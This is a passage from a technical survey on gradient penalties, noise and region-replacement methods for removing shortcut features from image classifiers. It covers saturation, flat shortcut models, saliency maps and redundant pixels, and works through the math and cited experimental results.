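The formula predicts that the steeper model has a lower loss under noise, but its loss is actually higher. About 16% of draws move s below ½, where the model predicts the wrong label with high confidence. The loss on those draws grows almost in proportion to a. A Taylor expansion at s = 1 reflects only the flat part of the loss, so it leaves out these errors.

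Region noise has the same weakness if it is too narrow. With σ = 0.1, the exact added loss at a = 20 is only 0.0003, because the noise almost never reaches s = ½. With wide noise, the loss increases with the slope, so a penalty on the logit at least ranks these two models correctly, while the penalty derived from cross-entropy noise does not.

### Saturation inside the network

Changing the output cannot help if a hidden unit saturates. Suppose the region reaches the logit only through one sigmoid unit:

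h = 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − ½))), z = 10(h − ½).

Between s = 0 and s = 1, the logit rises from about −5 to 5. At s = 1, its gradient is 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009. The unit's slope, h(1 − h), is a factor in the gradient whether we differentiate the logit, the probability or the sum of log-probabilities. A tanh unit levels off in the same way, and so can the softmax that sets attention weights.

Clipped units are a more extreme case because their slope is exactly zero outside a fixed range. The two-unit ReLU switch that solved the running example with no penalty is a clipped unit built from two ordinary ReLUs. A sigmoid unit still has a small gradient at the training example, but the penalty may push its weights in the wrong direction, as with the unit above, where a steeper response lowers the squared gradient.

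Wide noise can bring such a unit out of saturation. By Reed and colleagues' formula for a unit shaped like the normal distribution function, noise with σ = 0.5 reduces an input weight of 20 to about 2 in the unit's average response. This average has a substantial slope at s = 1, where the original unit is flat.

### When the penalty starts

If the shortcut saturates the output before the penalty acts, a penalty on the probability or the loss may have too little signal left to remove it. The running example shows how large this effect can be. Let a be the only trainable parameter, and minimize the cross-entropy plus λ = 10 times one of the squared gradients. Gradient descent with small steps then ends at these slopes:

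| Output differentiated | Final a, starting from a = 0 | Final a, starting from a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability | 0.19 | grows without limit |
| Loss | 0.05 | grows without limit |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both columns use the same objective and λ and differ only in the starting point. When the penalty is on the gradient of the probability, there is a barrier near a = 3. A model that starts below it settles at a small slope, and one that starts above it becomes steadily steeper. Applying the penalty early prevents this only if the penalty is strong enough. With λ below about 1.5, the barrier disappears and even a model that starts at a = 0 learns the shortcut.

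Real networks have many parameters and also learn from the core, so the barrier need not be so sharp. Varga and colleagues saw the loss-gradient penalty vanish as the network fitted its training data, and they warned that it must vanish "neither too quickly nor too slowly". On 2,000 MNIST images, the best weight for this penalty was 50, compared with 0.03 for a penalty on the logits. Adding a penalty on confident predictions lowered the best loss-gradient weight to 10 and raised accuracy from 97.89% to 98.07%. Keeping the probabilities away from 1 may have kept the gradient penalty active longer, though the images contained no shortcut.

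Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *From Hope to Safety* that a late penalty can still work. They took networks that already relied on a shortcut and fine-tuned them for ten epochs. In ImageNet, the shortcut was a timestamp that they added to half of the training images of tench, a fish. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it was a shirt collar, which rarely appears with blond hair. They compared Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty with their own method, RR-ClArC, which penalizes the gradient of the logits with respect to the network's internal features, along the direction that represents the shortcut. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images that contain the timestamp or collar.

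| Data set and network | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 77.6 |

Both penalties improved accuracy in every case, so a learned shortcut can still leave enough gradient to correct it. RR-ClArC's lead on ImageNet doesn't show that logits are the better output, because the two methods also take the gradient with respect to different variables. Dreyer and colleagues didn't apply the same penalties from the beginning of training, so their results don't show how much is lost by applying them later.

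Starting the penalty early in training is still a sensible precaution. It can keep both the output and the hidden units from saturating, because the penalty acts while the weights on the region are small. Starting early does not help with a pretrained network that already uses the shortcut, and it helps least when the penalty uses the sum of log-probabilities, because that penalty is weakest when predictions are nearly uniform.

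### Penalizing the logits

A penalty on the logits removes the saturation caused by the softmax, even when training starts late. Direct comparisons with other outputs modestly favour logits. On 2,000 MNIST images, Varga and colleagues measured 97.63% accuracy when penalizing the gradients of the probabilities and 97.76% when penalizing those of the logits. A version that needs less computation, which penalized a random combination of the logits, scored 97.79%. Of these three penalties, only the random combination and the probabilities differed significantly. The loss-gradient penalty scored 97.89% on MNIST, but on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs it scored 57.5%, against 59.2% for the random combination of logits. These results measure ordinary accuracy, for which a penalty that vanishes once the network fits the data may be harmless or even helpful.

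Dreyer and colleagues compared the two on shortcuts and report in an appendix that logits gave more stable results than summed log-probabilities. The log-probabilities helped when the shortcut was the brightness of hand X-rays used to estimate a child's age, but they failed to remove the ImageNet timestamp. Softmax saturation cannot explain that failure, since the gradient of the summed log-probabilities doesn't vanish for confident predictions, but the number of classes might. With K = 1,000, the factor 1 − K·pⱼ is zero for a uniform prediction and −999 for the predicted class when the model is fully confident, so a few confident images could dominate the penalty.

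More recent papers penalize logit gradients without testing the alternatives. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where land birds and water birds usually appear on matching backgrounds. An image generator edited the backgrounds of some training images, and the edited pixels served as the mask for the penalty. Accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the edited images, and 80.7% when a gradient penalty on the correct class's logit was also applied throughout training. A logit penalty can therefore add to the benefit of replacing the region, but the experiment did not test whether a probability penalty would have done worse.

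Penalizing only the gradient of the correct class's logit can also miss a network's dependence on a patch. If the network keeps that logit constant and lowers all the others when the patch appears, its prediction depends on the patch but the penalty is zero. Penalizing the gradient of the sum of all the logits does not solve this, because a rise in one logit can cancel a fall in another. Dreyer and colleagues gave each logit a random sign for each example before adding them, while Varga and colleagues used random Gaussian weights. In both cases the cross terms average to zero, so the expected penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients of all the logits. This requires one gradient calculation per example instead of one per class.

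Another candidate is the log-odds of the correct class,

log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) = z_y − log Σ e^(zⱼ), summed over all j ≠ y.

With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the logits, so its gradient in the running example equals *a*. The log-odds does not change when the same amount is added to every logit, and its gradient does not vanish when predictions are uniform. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-odds to trace a language model's predictions back to training data, and shows that the cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p_y. That paper takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, so it does not test whether the log-odds would work well as a region penalty.

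### Comparing two values of the region

Saturation is also a standard argument for explanation methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, that compare an input with a reference instead of taking the gradient at one point. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations for the two inputs. Ross conceded in his thesis that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and that these methods are better at identifying which features matter.

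In the running example with a = 20, changing s from 1 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.9999, but extrapolating linearly from the gradient at s = 1 gives a fall of only 0.0009. Integrated gradients with a reference of s = 0 gives the correct 0.9999. As a penalty, however, this score is not much better than the gradient. It equals tanh(a/4), which is close to its maximum at a = 20, and its derivative with respect to a is only 0.00005 there, so a small change in the slope hardly reduces the penalty.

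In *GAUGE*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction by multiplying the logit's gradient by the distance to a reference value. They used logits to avoid softmax saturation. They proved that the estimate's error is at most half the largest curvature between the input and the reference, times the squared distance. The logit in the running example is linear, so the bound is zero and the estimate is exact. If a logit depends on a saturated hidden unit, the curvature between the two points is large and the bound allows a large error.

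Finite differences can deal with that case. The penalty

λ (z(c, s′) − z(c, s))²

compares the logits for two values of the region directly. For the saturated hidden unit above, it is about 100λ for s = 1 and s′ = 0, and training can reduce it by shrinking the weight of 10 from that unit to the logit. The step has to leave the flat part of the unit. At s′ = 0.9, the logit is only 0.003 lower than at s = 1, so the penalty is again almost zero.

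A finite difference can also use the loss, because the loss saturates only when the model is right. At a = 20, it rises from nearly 0 to 10 as s moves from 1 to 0 with the label still 1. Varga and colleagues describe an earlier defence against adversarial examples that searched for a perturbed input and penalized the change in the loss, as an approximation to the loss-gradient penalty. With large steps, the change in the loss no longer approximates that penalty, which is an advantage in a saturated model. The user then has to decide which values of s′ are realistic, as in region replacement.

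## Models that are flat at every training point and still depend on the region

The two-unit ReLU switch and the saturated sigmoid both let a model follow the shortcut with little or no gradient penalty. More generally, a gradient penalty measures the slope at only a finite number of inputs, so a smooth function can have zero slope at all of them while predicting every label from the region alone. Limiting how fast the gradient can change rules this out, but it can also prevent the model from learning the core.

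### A perfect penalty score with full dependence

Consider any finite training set in which the region alone determines the label. Let r be the smallest distance between two different region values, and define

φ(t) = e^(−1/t) for t > 0, and φ(t) = 0 otherwise,

ψ(t) = φ(2 − t) / (φ(2 − t) + φ(t − 1)).

The function ψ equals 1 up to t = 1, falls smoothly to 0 at t = 2 and stays there. Now take the model

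f(c, s) = Σₖ yₖ ψ(4‖s − sₖ‖/r),

where the sum runs over the distinct region values sₖ, each with its label yₖ. Each term is a flat-topped hill of height yₖ around sₖ. The hills end at a distance of r/2, so they never overlap, and the model fits every label exactly.

The output is constant within r/4 of each training value, so the gradient on the region is zero at every training example. The same is true for anything computed from f, such as a probability. The penalty is therefore zero for every λ. All higher derivatives are zero there too, so penalizing curvature at the training points would not help. Yet f still depends on the region, and its formula does not include the core c.

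In the running example, f is 0 up to s = ½ and 1 from s = ¾ to s = 1. Its gradient penalty on the training data is zero, but it is right half the time when a coin flip determines s.

The ISIC skin images don't quite meet the assumption, since images without a patch can have either label. But a network could still classify the lesion sensibly and add a fixed amount to the benign score when a patch is present. This would not increase the penalty if the added amount stayed constant under small changes to the pixels of each training image.

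In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a related result for data that lie on a low-dimensional surface within the input space. For any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on the whole surface and almost any gradient maps. This covers test data as well as training data, but the gradient can be chosen freely only in directions in which the data do not vary. They and other groups have also produced such networks, but they altered the gradients on purpose, so these networks are not evidence that ordinary training with a gradient penalty produces similar ones.

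### How much smoothness rules it out

Fix a core and move the region's values along a straight line from s to s′, a distance Δ away. Let g(t) be the output after a distance t, and suppose the slope is zero at both ends, so that g′(0) = g′(Δ) = 0. Suppose also that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L:

|g′(t) − g′(u)| ≤ L|t − u|.

The slope at t can then be at most Lt, because it started from zero, and at most L(Δ − t), because it has to return to zero. The total change h in the output is the integral of the slope, so

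h ≤ ∫₀^Δ L·min(t, Δ − t) dt = LΔ²/4,

which gives

L ≥ 4h/Δ².

In the running example, h and Δ are both 1, so L must be at least 4. The function with L = 4 is 2s² up to s = ½ and 1 − 2(1 − s)² after that. The smooth step 3s² − 2s³ has L = 6. If training could only produce functions with L = 1, then zero slope at both ends would limit the effect of the shortcut to ¼.

The threshold applies when the slope is zero at both ends for the same core. But most photographs appear in training with only one version of the region, so the penalty acts at only one end. The slope can then keep growing all the way to the other end, so the output can change by up to LΔ²/2 and the threshold falls to 2h/Δ². Real training also leaves some slope, and if a slope of up to ε remains at both ends, the output can change by an extra εΔ.

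The condition is easier to meet when the training data include intermediate region values. If training examples with the same core divide the path into n equal gaps, and the model has zero slope at each example, the output can change by at most LΔ²/(4n) along the path. Ten gaps would raise the threshold in the running example from 4 to 40. A gradient penalty should therefore work better on patches that vary gradually in colour than on a shortcut that is either present or absent.

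The original Decoy-MNIST, with its small grey square, is a favourable case for the gradient penalty. The squares for neighbouring digits differ by 25 of 255 grey levels in each of 16 pixels, a distance of 0.39 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A network needs L ≥ 260 to change a logit by 10 between two such squares with zero slope at both. For the squares of 0 and 9, which are much further apart, L ≥ 3.2 is enough. A network that distinguishes all ten shades while staying flat at each one must therefore compute a function whose slope changes very quickly, which may be one reason the penalty did so well on this data set.

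A ReLU network has no finite L because its slope jumps, but it must still meet a weaker condition, that the jumps along the path add up to at least 2h/Δ. The average slope over the path is h/Δ, so the slope must rise from zero to at least h/Δ and then return to zero.

Weight decay can enforce a limit on L in networks with smooth activations. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that products of the layers' weight norms bound the Hessian of a fully connected network, and that a bound on the Hessian limits how far the gradient can move between two points. For one hidden layer of softplus units with sharpness β and a linear output, the calculation is short and gives

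L ≤ (β/4)‖a‖‖W_S‖²,

where a contains the output weights and W_S the weights from the region to the hidden units. With β = 1, a network needs ‖a‖‖W_S‖² of at least 16 to solve the running example from s alone while staying flat at both ends. In deeper networks the bound multiplies the norms of all the layers, so it can be far above the true curvature.

### What the smoothing costs

A limit on L does not by itself stop a model from using the core, because a straight line has L = 0. The trouble starts when the core requires a response that rises and falls again. Suppose the label is 1 at c = 0 and 0 at c = −0.5 and c = 0.5. For points a distance d apart,

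|f(d) + f(−d) − 2f(0)| ≤ Ld²,

and the left side has to be 2, so L ≥ 8. A smoothing method that keeps L below 4 in every direction would rule out the flat shortcut model, but the network could no longer fit these labels from the core.

Weight decay constrains the model more than a limit on L would, because it reduces slopes as well as curvature. Ghitu and colleagues object that it applies regardless of which inputs matter and so hampers learning from the core. Heo and colleagues considered giving the region its own smoothness setting, but note that deep networks have no separate parameters for each input dimension. This is an obstacle in convolutional networks and for patches that move, but in a fully connected network with a fixed region, one could apply stronger weight decay to W_S alone.

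On the small-patch Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the earlier methods dropped quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. We would expect this if weak smoothing leaves the shortcut available and strong smoothing damages the core. But the threshold can't explain why accuracy barely depended on the masks, because without the gradient penalty a model can use the shortcut linearly, which needs no curvature. Weight decay must also have discouraged the shortcut in some other way, perhaps because a decoy of 16 pixels requires larger weights than a digit spread over many.

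### Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues

Heo and colleagues tried to prove that a gradient penalty needs a smooth model. Their Theorem 1 uses the same Gaussian process as their theorem on perturbations, with one core feature c and one region feature s. They fit it to the labels and also to N extra observations, which state that the slope along s is zero at each training example. This is possible because differentiation is a linear operation, so the values and slopes of a Gaussian process have a joint normal distribution. The fitted function is then a weighted sum of terms centred on the training examples. The theorem states that

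f(c, s + δ) − f(c, s) ≥ 2δρ · Θ(c²s⁶ + δc²s⁵),

where ρ is the mean of 1/θ² and θ is the length scale. They conclude that the output can only be stable if ρ is very small, which means that the function is very smooth.

The inequality cannot hold in general, because its right side does not contain the labels. If every label is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so changing s has no effect on the output. If every label changes sign, the fitted function does too, so a change in s that raised the output now lowers it by the same amount.

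The labels disappear during the proof. Heo and colleagues multiply several lower bounds by fitted coefficients that can be negative, and a negative coefficient reverses an inequality. They also treat these coefficients as constants when averaging over length scales, although the coefficients depend on the length scale. One step replaces an inequality with an approximation that assumes s is much further than δ from every training value, which excludes changes that start at a training example. The printed covariance between two slopes lacks a term in 1/θ², so it gives the slope at any single point a variance of zero.

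The conclusion is nevertheless right in a case small enough to solve exactly. Take one training example at (c, s) = (0, 0) with label −1 and one at (1, 1) with label 1, so that the core and the shortcut predict the label equally well. Use the same length scale θ for both features. With zero slope along s at both examples, moving s from 0 to 1 at c = 0 changes the output by

1 − a·e^(−a/2) / (2 sinh a − a), where a = 1/θ².

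Without the slope observations, the change is exactly 1 for every θ, since the fit then treats c and s alike.

| Length scale θ | Change without slope observations | Change with slope observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.02 |

Zero slope at the training examples has almost no effect on the shortcut when the function can vary over short distances, but nearly removes it when the function varies slowly. For large θ, the change is about 1/(2θ²), which matches the factor ρ in the theorem.

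A long length scale only makes sharp functions unlikely, but a limit on L excludes them. If the two examples had the same core, the exact fit would have to change by 2 between them, whatever the length scale.

### Does training find such functions?

Gradient descent will not necessarily reach a flat shortcut model, even though one exists. Once the penalty starts to discourage a straight-line response to the shortcut, the network can reduce both the loss and the penalty by switching to the core, or by continuing to use the region and bending its response until it is level at the training examples. Switching needs less curvature if the core is easy to learn, but bending may be easier if the core is difficult or ambiguous.

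A two-dimensional experiment by Heo and colleagues gives the clearest sign that training can, at least in part, flatten a model at the training points while leaving it dependent on the region. The decision boundary curved between the training points without weight decay and straightened with a weight decay of 1. However, the evidence is a plot of a few fitted networks without error rates, and the network with the curved boundary still relied largely on the core.

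The evidence for images is indirect. Heo and colleagues measured input gradients at the training images of their half-image Decoy-MNIST, for models trained with the gradient penalty and with IBP-Ex. The table gives the median gradient norm on the decoy, the median ratio of that norm to the norm on the digit, and worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Gradient on the decoy | Decoy relative to digit | Worst-group accuracy |
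|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |

The penalty made the gradient on the decoy almost 3,000 times smaller than IBP-Ex did, yet worst-group accuracy was about the same. Part of the difference in gradients may reflect the scale of the outputs, since dividing every logit by 1,000 would divide the gradient by 1,000 without changing any predictions. The ratio does not depend on scale, and it was five times worse for the penalty.

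The medians imply a typical gradient on the digit of about 0.009 for the penalty and 130 for IBP-Ex, which fits the view of Heo and colleagues that the penalty also weakened the response to the digit. But a network that is flat at the training images and steep between them could produce the same numbers. Testing the same digits with matching decoys and with random ones could distinguish the two explanations. An over-smoothed network would do badly in both tests, while a network that still used the decoy would do badly only with random ones.

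The gradient fragility scores of Ghitu and colleagues cover region values away from the training examples. Ghitu and colleagues also divided the score on the region by the score on the core. On the small-patch Decoy-MNIST, the penalty lowered this ratio from 1.50 to 0.57. On Decoy-DERM, the skin images with a coloured corner patch, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.99, so the penalty did not make the gradient steadier on the patch than on the rest of the image. Cert-R4 lowered the ratio to 0.003. A high fragility score means that a hidden response to the patch is possible, but does not prove there is one.

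Training can therefore produce such functions, at least in small networks, but nobody has measured how common they are in image models. Training does not always produce them, since the penalty succeeded on the original Decoy-MNIST.

### Small noise misses the same functions

Noise can detect a flat shortcut model only if it reaches the part where the output changes. Consider a single region value and a model with zero slope at the training example. If its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, noise ε moves the output by at most Lε²/2. For the smoothest model that changes by h across a gap Δ, L is 4h/Δ², and the average squared change under Gaussian noise is at most

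12h²(σ/Δ)⁴.

With σ at a tenth of the gap, this is 0.0012h². Halving σ makes it 16 times smaller.

Giving the noisy loss a larger weight could compensate for this, but only if the output changes gradually. If the hill has a flat top, the noise may produce no change for the weight to amplify. In the running example, the hill is level for ¼ on either side of s = 1. Noise with σ = 0.05 goes beyond that in fewer than one in a million draws, so training will hardly ever produce an example that contradicts the shortcut.

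Making σ comparable to Δ fixes the problem for noise, but no choice of λ fixes it for the gradient penalty, because the input gradients on the region are already zero at every training point.

### Why a clean saliency map is not enough

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the output, usually by plotting the input gradient. A flat shortcut model depends on the plaster, yet its map is blank there at every training image, so a blank area doesn't prove that a model ignores the plaster. A gradient penalty trains the model to produce these blank areas.

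*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) states in Proposition 3.5 that the gradient perfectly separates models whose output barely moves within a distance δ from models whose output moves at least twice as much, provided δ is small enough. The proposition gives one δ for a whole class of models, which requires an unstated limit on curvature. Without that limit, for every δ, a model with a narrow enough flat-topped hill is a counterexample. If gradients change at a rate of at most L, and the average slope is at most ε/2 for the first kind of model and at least ε for the second, then δ ≤ ε/(2L) is sufficient. For most networks, a plaster changes the input by much more than that.

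Methods that compare the input with a baseline do not solve the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, can do no better than random guessing at this task when the class of models is rich enough. In their experiments, plain gradients could beat both methods on simple tables of data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing. They changed only single pixels, by up to 10% of their range, so a method might do better on a whole patch.

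The mismatch between maps and behaviour appears in medical images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the positive images came from one camera view, and in testing the relationship was reversed. The table gives each network's area under the curve (AUC) and the overlap between the pixels with the largest input gradients and the area that experts marked. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance level.

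| Training method | AUC | Overlap with expert area |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty, summed log-probabilities | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty, difference of logits | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the area shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Internal features trained to hide whether pixels were shuffled | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Internal features matched with and without shuffling | 0.68 | 0.08 |

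The method with the best maps did no better than guessing, and the one that generalized best had slightly worse maps than ordinary training. The camera view also changes how the lungs look, so part of the shortcut lies inside the area the experts marked, where a penalty on the outside cannot remove it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about flat shortcut models, but better evidence against judging a network by its maps. On Viviano and colleagues' synthetic images, where the shortcut did lie outside the marked area, better maps accompanied better generalization.

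### Swapping the region

A direct test of whether a model depends on the region holds the core fixed, changes the region and compares the outputs. For the flat-topped model in the running example, swapping s between 0 and 1 changes every prediction, although the gradient is zero before and after the swap.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) used this test on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding the same meaningless patch to 9,000 test images of things other than automobiles changed 33.5% of predictions for networks that had learned the shortcut and 1.2% for comparable clean networks. Further training on relevant counterexamples lowered the 33.5% to about 10% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%.

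Counting changed predictions misses cases where the region affects the logits but not the predicted class. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) instead feeds the model 100 random values for the shortcut and measures the standard deviation of the outputs, which should be zero if the shortcut has no effect. By this measure, most of the regularization methods it tested failed when the shortcut was correlated with features that nobody had identified in advance.

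The number of swaps determines how small an effect the test can exclude. If none of n independent swaps changes a prediction, the true share of swaps that would change one is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.03% for 9,000 images. This bound applies only to the kind of swap tested, so a network that ignores green plasters may still respond to blue ones. A badly painted replacement can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. For ISIC, the most informative swap would add realistic plasters to images of malignant lesions, a combination absent from the training data.

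## Regions with many pixels that carry the same signal

In a linear model, penalizing input gradients on a region is exactly equivalent to adding noise to it, yet both can leave the model dependent on the region. This happens when many pixels carry the same signal, because the model can then rely heavily on the region while depending very little on any one pixel. The two methods disagree for flat models and ReLU switches, where wide noise exposes a shortcut that the penalty misses.

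### Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues

Heo and colleagues demonstrated this with a small regression problem. Each of D region pixels equals the label y, and one core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/K, so a larger K makes the core feature more reliable. A linear model predicts y from all D + 1 inputs, with independent noise of variance σ² added to each region pixel during training.

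Suppose the labels vary widely compared with the noise. The weights then have to sum to 1, because otherwise the prediction would be wrong by a multiple of y. If the region's weights add up to W, the core's weight is 1 − W. Giving each pixel an equal share W/D keeps the error lowest, and the average squared error is

(1 − W)²/K + σ²W²/D.

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W = D/(D + Kσ²).

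For K = 10 and σ = 1, the region's total weight is 0.09 with one pixel, 0.5 with ten and 0.99 with a thousand. Proposition 1 is the case σ = 1. If the labels vary less, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ratio of the region's total weight to the core's weight remains D/(Kσ²).

The proof leaves out the clean loss that Avg-Ex, the random-noise method, uses alongside the noisy loss. If the two losses count equally, σ²/2 replaces σ² in the formula. With ten pixels, the region's weight then rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

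A gradient penalty gives the same weights as the noise. The gradient on the region is the list of pixel weights, whose squared length is W²/D. If the loss is (f − y)², a penalty with λ = σ² adds σ²W²/D, the same amount the noise adds.

Noise fails here because independent errors average out. The mean of D noisy pixels has a noise variance of only σ²/D, so the mean of a thousand pixels still predicts the label almost perfectly. The gradient penalty also fails, because splitting a weight of 1 into a thousand weights of 0.001 divides the sum of squared weights by a thousand.

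A gradient map would make this model look safe. With a thousand pixels in the region, the core feature has a weight of about 0.01 and each region pixel about 0.001. The core would appear ten times as bright as any pixel in the region, although the region has 99% of the total weight.

### Changing the structure of the noise

Now suppose training adds the same random shift, again with variance σ², to every pixel in the region. Averaging over the pixels no longer removes the noise, so the error becomes (1 − W)²/K + σ²W², which does not depend on the number of pixels. The table gives the region's total weight for K = 10 and σ = 1.

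| Change to the region | Total weight W | D = 1 | D = 10 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise on each pixel | D/(D + Kσ²) | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| One shift shared by all pixels | 1/(1 + Kσ²) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Replacement with a draw independent of the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of noise have the same average squared length, Dσ², so the difference between them comes entirely from how the noise is correlated across pixels.

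A gradient penalty can reproduce either kind. In a linear model, noise with covariance matrix V adds ∇ₛfᵀV∇ₛf to the squared error, the same form as the gradient term in SITAR's small-noise theorem. Independent noise gives the ordinary penalty, σ²‖∇ₛf‖². The shared shift gives

σ² (Σ ∂f/∂s_d)², summed over the region's pixels s_d,

which penalizes the derivative along the direction in which all pixels change equally. The ordinary penalty is weak in this example because it treats this direction like any other.

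However, the direction of the shared shift has to match the signal. Suppose half of the pixels equal y and the other half equal −y. Subtracting one half from the other cancels any shift that all pixels share, so the model can recover the label exactly from the region, and W is 1 for every σ. The shared shift is then worse than independent noise, which would still give W = D/(D + Kσ²).

Replacing the region doesn't require knowing the direction. One way is to copy the region from a randomly chosen training image of any class, which preserves the natural relationships between its pixels. For a linear model, the average squared change in the output under such a swap is 2∇ₛfᵀC∇ₛf, where C is the covariance matrix of the region's values across the training set. A gradient penalty that used C in place of V would therefore concentrate on the patterns in which the region varies in the training data.

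Drawing each replacement pixel separately would be riskier for a neural network. If 1,000 pixels take independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.009. The network would train only on speckled regions of medium brightness, so it might still respond to a uniformly white one. A linear model would not have this problem, since its weight on the region would still be zero.

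### Half an image of decoy

Redundancy helps explain why random noise did so badly on the half-image Decoy-MNIST, where 1,176 of the network's 2,352 input values come from the decoy. With K = 10, the strongest noise Heo and colleagues tried, σ = 2, would leave a weight of 0.97 on a region of that size, compared with 0.29 on the 16-pixel square of the original Decoy-MNIST. These figures are only a rough guide because the real network is not linear and K is an arbitrary choice.

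The proposition is less useful for explaining why PGD-Ex also left some dependence on the decoy. Heo and colleagues present it as an example of what happens when training estimates the worst case badly, and random noise does estimate it badly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that tiny coordinated changes to many inputs can shift a linear model's output in proportion to the number of inputs. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest change that could fool it.

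In the linear model, though, the worst case is easy to find, and it changes the output by κW however many pixels there are. Training on this worst case alone sets W to zero once κ exceeds √(π/(2K)), which is about 0.4 for K = 10. Giving the clean loss equal weight doubles the threshold to about 0.8. Redundant pixels therefore do not weaken exact worst-case training, at least in this model.

The search in a real network may stop at a local maximum, which could explain PGD-Ex's results. IBP-Ex did no better, but its bounds cover every change inside the box, so a local maximum can't explain its results. Its box may have been too narrow, since Heo and colleagues never set κ above 2 for this method.

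This leaves the large gain from combining PGD-Ex with a gradient penalty partly unexplained. The linear model predicts no such gain, because a wide enough worst-case search removes the region by itself. The penalty may make the network smoother near each training image, so that the search finds changes closer to the true worst case, but Heo and colleagues did not test this.

### Penalties along one direction

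The brightness of a whole image is an example of a signal that all pixels share. Dreyer and colleagues brightened some of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, so that brightness became a shortcut for age. They then fine-tuned the networks with several corrections and tested them with every X-ray brightened. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Network | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
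|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 70.3 |

The input-gradient penalty had almost no effect, while RR-ClArC, which penalizes only one direction h in the network's internal features, did best. Part of the difference came from the mask. The brightness shortcut was everywhere, so the mask had to cover the whole image, including the bones, and the pixelwise penalty discouraged the network from using the hand as well as the brightness.

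A-ClArC is a perturbation method that uses the same direction h. It moves the internal features of every training image along h to the average value for brightened images. This is like replacing a region with one fixed patch, so the model's response to other values is never tested during training. A-ClArC did worse than RR-ClArC, so perturbing a model is not always better than penalizing it.

Finding the right direction, h, is a problem for both methods. The obvious estimate, the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate images with the shortcut from images without it, can be wrong because the direction that best separates two groups is not always the direction from one group to the other. Dreyer and colleagues compared each estimate with the true average change in the features when they added the shortcut. Directions from linear classifiers and other regression methods had a cosine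 similarity below 0.6 with this change, while a direction computed from the covariance between the features and the shortcut label scored above 0.9 and also gave the best corrections. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a version for graded labels, which would suit a shortcut that varies by degree, such as brightness.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a directional penalty on an even simpler case. Each image contains a small red square on a plain background. The brightness of the square determines the class, but the brightness of the background also predicts the class in training. In the symmetric version, the background matches the class in 98% of each class's images. In the asymmetric version, one class has bright backgrounds in 98%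 of its images, and the other has bright and dark backgrounds equally often.

Without a correction, worst-group accuracy was 1.8% in the symmetric version and 12.0% in the asymmetric one. RR-ClArC raised these to 53.6% and 81.0%, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation raised them to 88.3% and 78.0%. The latter method uses an image generator to alter each training image until the classifier's prediction changes. If the true class has not changed, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. On these data, such an edit must change the brightness of the whole background, so it acts as a structured perturbation.

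The comparison favours the edits somewhat, because a network trained on balanced data judged whether the true class had changed. The scores are also unstable. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true background labels with automatic labels that were almost identical, RR-ClArC's score in the symmetric version rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. They had only two validation images for each rare combination of square and background, which made it hard to choose good settings. They did not test pixelwise noise or a pixelwise penalty, so the results show that structured corrections can work but not how much the structure helps.

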